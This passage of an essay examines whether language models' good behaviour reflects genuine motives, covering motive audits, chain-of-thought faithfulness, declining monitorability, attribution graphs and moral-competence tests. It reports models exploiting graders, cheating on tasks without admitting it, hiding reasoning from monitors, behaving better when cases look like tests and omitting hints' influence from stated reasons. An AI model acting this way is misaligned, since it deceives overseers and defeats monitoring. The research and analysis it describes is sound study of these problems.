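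The measure is better for comparisons than for estimating how often a model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, it detected suspicion less often than the model stated it outright, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Detecting suspicion also does not show that it affected the answer, so the suppression experiments are still needed.

### Motives that are too easy to find

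A planted motive may be much easier to find than one that forms in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on the same unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

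$$\bar{\delta} = \overline{h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}}$$

Steering a model with this difference made it produce text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated requests. An automated investigator that received these results and could ask five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

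Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's values. Three models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted unrelated text better.

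The feature that was active in all 100 conversations with the planted Claude model could partly be such a trace, though weakening it did change what the model did. But a motive built up gradually from millions of varied training examples might be represented less constantly, or by more features. This objection applies less to the promise-breaking experiment, because the motive studied there came from o3's own training.

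The most direct remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. However, some models then learned the false facts less well. Højmark and colleagues faced the same trade-off and left ordinary text out of their training because they wanted the new beliefs to come up readily while the models worked.

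Researchers can also let the motive develop through reinforcement learning, as Redwood did, instead of describing it in documents. Another improvement would be to include models with good motives. The audits of the planted Claude model involved only a model that exploited its graders, so an auditor who always reported approval-seeking would have succeeded. In a harder trial, auditors would receive a mixture of honest and approval-seeking models that behave alike in ordinary conversations, and would have to tell them apart using only internal evidence. The honest models would be difficult to make, because training that rewards honest answers can also teach a model to seek approval by being honest. Before the trial, researchers could use fine-tuned copies to check which models stay honest when they believe the grader rewards something else.

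## Stated moral reasons and the causes of the answer

Auditors could also read the reasons a model gives for its own answers. Suppose a user mentions a coworker's tip about a cryptocurrency, and the model warns that they could lose their retirement savings. The risk to the savings is a good *justification* because it makes the warning right. An *explanation* names what produced the warning, which could be the risk or just the mention of a coworker's tip. If the user asks why the model gave the warning and the model cites the risk, its answer is a *report*, a claim about the explanation. The report can be false even if the justification is sound, because a good reason may have played no part in producing the warning. This is why Davidson held that a reason explains an action only if it also caused the action.

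### People's reports about themselves

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report the causes of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their choices and instead infer them from common beliefs about what affects such choices. Psychologists call sincerely inventing an explanation *confabulation*.

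Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* that the shoppers may have been right to deny choosing a pair for its position. A shopper who compares the pairs from left to right, and switches whenever the next one seems no worse, will tend to choose the last pair without caring where it lies. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted that people often explain past choices badly, but argued that they can accurately report what they are attending to while they work. If models are similar, the text a model writes while solving a problem should be more informative than an explanation it gives afterwards.

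Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that a quick intuition usually produces a moral judgement, and that people then reason to support it, as a lawyer defends a client. His best-known evidence comes from responses to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Many people said this was wrong because of the risk of inbreeding. When an interviewer reminded them of the contraception, they looked for another reason instead of changing their minds, and some finally said that they couldn't explain it but knew it was wrong.

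Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) returned to this story in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* and found that many people didn't believe the siblings would escape harm. The risk of harm may have been their real reason. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, objected that earlier reasoning can shape a quick intuition. A doctor who thought hard about consent as a student may now recoil at once from deceiving a patient, and her earlier reasons still help explain her verdict.

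### Tracing an answer through the network

In a network, researchers can try to trace the cause of an answer directly. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps a model took to produce a particular word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. One simple example traces how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

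The researchers first build a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. Features are easier to interpret than neurons, although their labels can be misleading. The researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. They also add an error term to make up the difference wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations.

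With attention fixed, the total input to a feature $t$ is a sum of separate contributions,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $s$ runs over the earlier features, the error terms and the words of the prompt, $a_s$ is how active each of these is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each product is one arrow in the graph. The researchers trace the arrows back from "Austin" to the prompt, remove the features and arrows that contribute little, and group features with related meanings. In the pruned graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

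So far, this describes only the replacement model. To check it in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

### A wrong hint on a hard sum

Lindsey and colleagues then gave Claude a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. The prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, which was wrong because the cosine is about 0.755. In its written steps, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get the user's answer.

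The graph traces the 0.8 to features for the hinted 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5. These fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the digit 8. Suppressing them in the original model made an answer starting with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the hint, Claude's steps consistently ended at the new number. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph shows Claude using the square root of 64, and Claude reached the right answer whatever the hint.

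Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the cosine case as a form of motivated reasoning. The 0.8 did not come from calculating the cosine, but the experiment did not identify the motive. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model attended to the hint, because their method does not trace what causes attention patterns. They suggest that features related to sycophancy or to using hints might be involved. The motive might have been to please the user, or Claude might have treated the user's result as evidence.

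The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model can also produce the same output as the original through different mechanisms. Interventions only partly test for this, because the procedure guarantees some of the predicted internal effects. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

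The researchers had also planted the hint themselves, so they had a clear guess about what to look for. An auditor asking why a model condemned a lie would often have no such guess.

### How often written reasoning mentions the cause

Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours, according to Anthropic, so most research on written reasoning uses a cheaper method. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, find the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and compute

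$$F = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

Written reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it mentions what actually influenced the answer, and $F$ measures this for hints.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, every example question in the prompt had the answer "(A)", which made the models more likely to choose "(A)". Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

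Those models were not trained with the reinforcement learning that now teaches models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models that were. They did better, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. When a sycophancy hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 53.9% of the time, so a reader looking for approval-seeking in the written reasoning would have missed it in nearly half of these cases.

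These rates are rough. Young reports that three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 changed answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that on sycophancy hints some of them agreed little more often than they would by chance. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. But a final answer may omit the hint because it is shorter than the reasoning, and a keyword search can count a passing mention as an acknowledgment.

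### Reasoning without writing

Written reasoning is useful even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading it reveals much more than watching only actions and final outputs in almost every setting studied. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) attributes this usefulness to the structure of a standard transformer, where information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A model with 80 layers can therefore perform at most about 80 layers of computation in sequence before it writes a token. A late result can return to an early layer only through the written text, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through that text.

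Recent models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected. Without writing out the steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

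In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their chains of thought as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. Better text prediction and some architectural changes also improved reasoning without written steps. The researchers expect that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

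*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the causal role of written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. This matters especially for moral answers, which rarely need a long calculation. A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing anything down could easily decide whether to warn someone about their pension before writing any reasoning.

### Reasons for moral verdicts

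Few studies have tested whether the reasons models give for moral verdicts are the ones that produced them. *MoReBench* (2025) notes a "stark absence" of research on how models reason in moral settings. It provides 1,000 dilemmas with scoring criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. These criteria mostly measure the quality of a model's justifications, so a model could score well on them even if the reasons it wrote had no influence on its choice. For many commercial models, outsiders also see only a generated summary of the reasoning, which may omit a cause mentioned in the full text.

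*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons that models wrote before and after deciding. In each of its 640 scenarios, a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. Models appealed more to duties and fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable, when they reasoned before deciding, and more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they explained a decision they had already made.

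An explanation written after a decision cannot have caused it, and a model can fit the explanation to the choice it has already written down, much as Haidt's subjects looked for support for their verdicts. But a difference between reasons written before and after a decision does not show that the later ones are false. Writing out reasons first may change how a model decides, so both sets could be accurate. Researchers could remove differences that come from the choice itself by comparing only scenarios in which the model made the same choice both times, but they would still have to look inside the network to learn which reasons influenced the decision.

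Other research suggests that moral language is a poor guide to what drives a verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, in which people at the highest stages appeal to universal principles. Nearly all the models used the language of the highest stages, even when they invoked different principles, and the researchers suspect this is a surface effect of alignment training. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), explicit deliberation made verdicts only a little more stable.

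*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers often overlook flaws in moral reasoning when they agree with the verdict. A model's good behaviour could therefore lead people to check its stated reasons less carefully.

### What models can report about themselves

Models can sometimes describe how they decide. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on choices between options such as condos, loans or holidays. The choices followed randomly generated weights, so that one option beat another if it had the higher total

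$$U = \sum_i w_i\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is how much of some attribute the option has, such as natural light, and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. The models could then report the weights with some accuracy, although the examples had never stated them. Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually want in a condo, as Nisbett and Wilson thought their subjects guessed the causes of their choices. Training the models to report their weights made them more accurate, even about decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make.

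A model could also produce such a report by imagining a few choices and noticing which option it would pick. The report would be accurate, but based on the model's behaviour rather than on the process behind that behaviour.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models have access to their internal states. He added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also added the direction for bread to its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The claim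 of intention depended on an internal state, but the reason was confabulated, because Lindsey had inserted the word himself.

Models' self-reports are less reliable when they have done something wrong. Every model that AISI tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. A model's self-description can also change without a matching change in its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues steered models so that they described themselves as cautious while taking more risks.

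### What a match or a mismatch shows

A model's stated reason fails as an explanation if it did not help produce the answer. It may still be a good justification, and the model need not have had a bad motive. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. But if a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them. Claude's report is false, but nothing suggests that it is trying to deceive anyone. Similarly, a model could learn from human writing to give the usual reasons for telling the truth, even though something else causes it to tell the truth.

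A match between a model's stated reason and the cause of its answer is also limited evidence about its motive. Plunkett and colleagues found that training can improve a model's explanations, and this can happen without changing its motives. Even a correct explanation may leave out the motive. For example, a model that warned a user because of the risk to their savings may still have done so to get a grader's approval.

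A model's stated reason may also match the cause of its answer by coincidence, because the best justification for an answer is often its cause too. To check this, a researcher could have the model answer the cryptocurrency question with one word, "sell" or "keep", and suppress its representation of the risk only while it chooses. In some cases the model would presumably still say "sell", for another reason. The researcher would then end the intervention and ask why it chose that word. The user's message still contains an excellent reason to sell, so a model that only finds a good justification would cite the risk as often as it does without the intervention. The risk should come up less often if the model's explanation depends on what actually caused its answer.

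## Whether a general enough imitation is the virtue

A model could learn from human writing which reasons good people give, and which acts follow from them, so thoroughly that it behaved well in every case anyone devised. It might then seem pointless to insist that the model only imitates virtue. The argument that it would have the virtue goes like this:

1. A virtue is a stable disposition to notice, weigh and respond to certain reasons.
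2. A mechanism that reproduces virtuous behaviour in every situation, new ones included, must notice, weigh and respond to those reasons.
3. So a mechanism of this kind has the virtue.

The philosopher John McDowell defended something close to the first premise in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He described a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and doubted that any set of rules could capture this sensitivity. If he is right, a mechanism that only followed a list of rules would eventually get a case wrong, which makes the second premise attractive too.

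### A table of kind replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine that threatens the second premise. He was attacking the idea that something is intelligent in conversation if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line.

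The programmers could write the replies that a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give. If she were kind, the machine would reply kindly to anything a user said during the hour-long conversation, but it would only be matching strings of letters. The programmers noticed every need and weighed every reason before the conversation began. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and it seems to lack kindness too.

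McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replied that Block had dismissed the table too quickly. Someone could automatically convert a program that models a human mind into a table of its responses. McDermott thinks that anyone who credits the program with mental states should also credit the table with them, because the table is only an optimised version of the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, makes it unintelligent.

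This dispute matters less for real networks, because none could contain the table. Block considers an estimate of about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense (a figure he calls arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains 100, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition. But a real network has to fit in a data centre. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can store at most $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it could not set aside even one bit for each of the $10^{15}$ possible opening sentences. To answer most of them well, it has to exploit what they have in common.

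The need for compression rules out a table, but not a collection of shortcuts. Block suggested a smaller machine that would combine some stored conversations with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user mentioned their father, ELIZA might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. It had about two hundred lines of code and could respond to any sentence without understanding the user's troubles. But it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities. The second premise is therefore most plausible for a network that has limited storage and behaves well in unfamiliar cases. Such a network would almost certainly have to represent things like need, risk and promises, and work out how they bear on a choice.

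### What a pretender can fake

A mechanism could notice and weigh the right reasons without responding to them as a kind person does. Block observed that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain without feeling any, whereas it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly pretend to be intelligent. Kindness is partly like intelligence, because working out what would help a frightened investor takes understanding, which a pretender would need too. But wanting the investor to be helped is more like pain, because someone with no kindness and an overwhelming desire to appear kind could act the same way.

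The argument for identity therefore depends on what "respond" means. If it means acting appropriately because one has noticed someone's need, the first premise does not describe kindness, since a skilled con man can respond in that way. If it means treating the need itself as a reason to help, the first premise is much more plausible, but the second is doubtful because a pretender treats the need as a clue to what would look kind.

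Defenders of the argument can point to the words "every situation". A pretender who was sure nobody would find out would have no reason to keep helping, so his behaviour would stop matching a kind person's. Read strictly, the second premise therefore excludes people who are kind only for approval, unless they think someone is always watching. But no finite set of tests can show that a model behaves well in every situation.

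The premise also allows for a mechanism that works out what a kind person would do and then does it, with no wish to look good. Block described a robot of this sort, which uses a theory of your psychology to deduce how you would respond to what you hear, and then responds that way. He thought the robot arguably does no thinking of its own, though he admitted that his argument for this was incomplete. A language model that predicts what a good assistant would say is more like this robot than like the con man.

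### Choice, feeling and history

Aristotle thought a just person must choose just acts for their own sake, which supports the stricter meaning of "respond". He also thought virtue requires the right feelings, as with the temperate person who is glad to abstain.

Whether a network could meet this requirement depends on what feelings are. If a feeling is a state that directs attention and makes some options harder to choose, researchers can look for one in the network. If a feeling has to involve experience, even a complete account of the network's computations might not show whether it has one. Kant, who admired people who help without sympathy, would not require the feeling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that current models lack moral competence in a strong sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But defining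 competence this way cannot establish whether a model has any concern for others, because that is partly an empirical question.

Some philosophers would also ask how the disposition came about, but a person's history seems more relevant to whether he deserves credit for a virtue than to whether he has it. In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed his body and, by coincidence, turned a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. The copy would seem to recognise his friends and write his articles, but Davidson denied that it had thoughts, because it had never learned what its words refer to. By similar reasoning, an exact copy of an honest man would not be honest on its first day. Yet the copy would return a lost wallet as readily as he would, through the same brain processes, and the wallet's owner could rely on either.

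Much of a language model's history consists of imitation. That alone should not disqualify it from having a virtue, because people begin by imitating too. Aristotle wrote that people become just by doing just acts, as they learn the lyre by playing it. A child who thanks her grandmother because her father told her to is repeating words, but some years later she may say them out of gratitude.

This reply shows that imitation can lead to virtue, but not that imitation is virtue. The child is not grateful when she says thank you on command. Her reason for saying it has to change, and practice does not guarantee that. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. They use this to explain why models trained to write insecure code do not become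 broadly malicious if the prompts ask for insecure code. The same could be true of good behaviour, since a child praised for playing a saint may also learn only to act.

Two ways of training a model to be discreet could also have different effects. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret. Training it to say "I don't know" would protect the secret as well as training it to say "I can't say", but "I don't know" is false, and Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the model's character more willing to lie.

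### An actor for every part

Aristotle thought that a skill, unlike a virtue, can serve opposite ends. A doctor can use medical knowledge to poison people as well as heal them, but justice does not make anyone good at injustice. A model that can write a convincing saint and an equally convincing villain seems to be skilled at portrayal without having the character of either.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots as playing roles, but note that a chatbot, unlike most actors, need not have a single role fixed in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the player tries to identify an object the model has supposedly thought of. When the player gives up, the model's reply names an object that fits all the earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits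 equally well, because no object was ever fixed. Similarly, they suggest, many characters are possible at the start of a conversation, and the range narrows as it goes on.

They draw on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by an author known as Janus, for the distinction between a *simulator*, the system that generates the text, and *simulacra*, the characters that appear in it. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. They conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath.

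If this were true of an AI assistant, its honesty would be like the object in the game, consistent with everything said so far but not settled. A researcher could check by regenerating a reply many times to see whether an assistant that gives frank financial advice sometimes gives a sales pitch instead. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and they said that further training might blur the distinction between simulator and character. They also noted that a model could commit to an object by writing it down where the player can't see it. Models that reason in writing before they answer can now do this.

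Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to portray in pretraining. They are unsure whether this explains all of an assistant's behaviour, and one of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than what the Assistant itself says. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin, cut off just before the result. If the coin landed heads, the assistant should calculate a dice probability, and if it landed tails, the assistant should help to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, it gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model it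 was built from typically gave each outcome about 50%.

The model was writing the user's words, so a preference confined to the Assistant's part should have had no effect. The network might have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits might carry over into everything the network writes. The network might also have learned to predict conversations that go the way the Assistant would like. Any of these would explain the effect without requiring any concern for the people who drink the water.

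The objection from acting is also weaker than it seems. A kind person can play Iago, so a model that can portray villains may still be virtuous. Its ability to do so shows only that portraying a saint well is not enough to establish virtue. A better test is what the actor does when the part has real consequences. An honest person playing a swindler would stop before anyone lost money. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a user deceived into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

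### The network's motive or the character's

When someone attributes a motive to a model, they could mean the network or the character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe several ways the two might be related. The last column of the table lists possible findings that would favour each view. (A shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction.)

| View | What directs the behaviour | Evidence in its favour |
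|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant's traits, which the network merely simulates | The network has no aims apart from its characters' |
| Masked shoggoth | The network's own aims, hidden behind the Assistant | The same alien aim distorts every character |
| Actor | Another human-like character who is playing the Assistant | The hidden character's aims sometimes override the Assistant's |
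| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | Changes of character serve a goal that no character has |

A router could mislead people even if all its characters were honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever someone asks about those games. Bob's denial would be sincere but would still mislead the user. A researcher could try to distinguish the two cases by asking about the Olympics and a 2022 election in the same message, because a lying Alice would know who won the election and Bob would not.

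The same ambiguity affects good acts. A model might warn a user in danger out of concern for their safety, or because it predicts that a good assistant would. To find out which, a researcher could keep the danger fixed and change what the model believes good assistants say, by fine-tuning it on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. The documents should describe only a custom, such as good assistants leaving financial warnings to banks. They should not suggest that warnings do harm or that someone else will warn this user, because a caring adviser would take that into account. If the model then stopped warning users who were still in danger, its warnings probably depended on the prediction.

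Some behaviour does depend on what a model has learned about its character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment they cite, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. These results don't show that a model's good behaviour is only a prediction about a character. Responding in German is a superficial trait, and stories about role models can also shape children's characters.

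Care could still be the motive for a warning that depends on such a prediction. To predict what a caring assistant would say, the network might represent the assistant as wanting the user to be safe and use that representation to choose the reply. The representation would then control what the system does, whereas a biographer's idea of what a miser wants doesn't control what the biographer does. It would count as a motive if it favoured whatever protected the user, regardless of where the network had learned it.

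But the network might also be disposed to play whatever character the text calls for, and then the care would last only while it played a caring character. Lu and colleagues' models drifted away from the Assistant character when users described emotional troubles. If those models cared about users only while playing the Assistant, their care became less reliable in the conversations where users most needed it.

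### The facsimile problem

Most tests of whether a model only imitates moral reasoning are based on its answers. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026, *Nature*) distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The paper's *facsimile problem* is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. This is especially hard to rule out because models have already seen the moral test questions that experts wrote for people, along with commentary on the answers, according to a UAB Reporter article about the paper (2026).

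Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests, which try to make an imitation fail where a competent reasoner would succeed. One way is to use cases the model is unlikely to have seen, such as their example of an unusual sperm donation within a family. A model that relied on familiar patterns might reject the donation for reasons that apply to typical cases of incest but not to this one.

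Researchers can also vary the details. If someone lies to their spouse, it matters morally whether the lie is to keep a surprise party secret, but not whether they tell it on a Monday or a Tuesday. The format of a question should not matter either, yet Haas and colleagues cite a case where models gave opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended. Another test is to argue with the model. It does badly if it gives up an appropriate answer under pressure, or reaches one only after the tester supplies supporting evidence.

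Models have had mixed results on tests like these. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes 1,000 cases in which eight models had to identify the morally relevant features. Irrelevant changes to the cases often altered how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed stable. The paper notes that such tests detect failures better than they certify success.

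In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) varied how models learned a person's demographic identity while keeping the dilemma the same. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the models had to infer the identity instead of reading an explicit label. The effect persisted when they inferred it correctly. Shafiei and colleagues call this performative compliance, meaning that a model is fairer when a case looks like a test of fairness. This explanation is plausible, though a label might also remind a sincere but inattentive judge to be careful.

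*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the morals of fables. The best models contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the choice. Newer models may do better, and Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. People are inconsistent too. In *Moral evaluations*, the notes for a Stanford course, one participant asks whether humans could prove their own competence by the same standard.

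Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that point out the moral features of a scenario in advance, because such tests do not show whether a model would notice those features on its own. The researchers also test whether models recognise that they need more information. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the assumption that an imitation should fail. But a model trained on enough debates might defend every step, as a lawyer can defend a client he believes to be guilty.

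Internal evidence could make these tests more informative. Suppose a model outputs an objection to the sperm donation on the grounds that it might harm the child. A researcher could suppress the model's representation of incest and, separately, its representation of harm to the child. If only the first change removed the objection, the model was probably following a familiar pattern.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a facsimile as having the surface form of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. The tests check the reasoning better than they check the commitments. Without being committed to honesty, a con man can recognise that a surprise party excuses a lie, ignore irrelevant details such as the day of the week, and hold his ground in an argument.

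### Outputs, reasoning and motives

A system that imitates only a good person's outputs can clearly lack her virtue. Block's lookup table would imitate them without any reasoning, and a model could do the same in familiar cases by following a script.

A good enough imitation of reasoning is reasoning. Marks and colleagues point out that predicting a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding a method of multiplication. A system that reliably solves such problems is multiplying. Similarly, a model that can identify what matters in unfamiliar moral cases and weigh it well is reasoning about morality, even if it learned to do so by predicting text. But a con man can reason equally well about what his victims need, so a system can imitate a good person's reasoning and still lack her virtue.

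Imitating the structure of her motives is much more demanding. To imitate kindness in this way, the network would need a state that favours the user's welfare for its own sake, not as a means to approval or a convincing portrayal. That state would have to combine with the network's beliefs to choose what helps, and keep its influence when the user, the grader or the assigned role called for something else. If a network had all this, its imitation could differ from kindness only if kindness also requires felt experience or a particular history. Experiments on the network's computations cannot settle whether it requires either.

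A partial copy is easier to imagine. A model might have a state that favours users' welfare throughout its ordinary work, but lose that state when someone asks the model to play a ruthless debt collector and gives it access to a real email account. If the model then sent real threats, it would lack the settled character that Aristotle required for virtue, however kindly it had treated everyone before.
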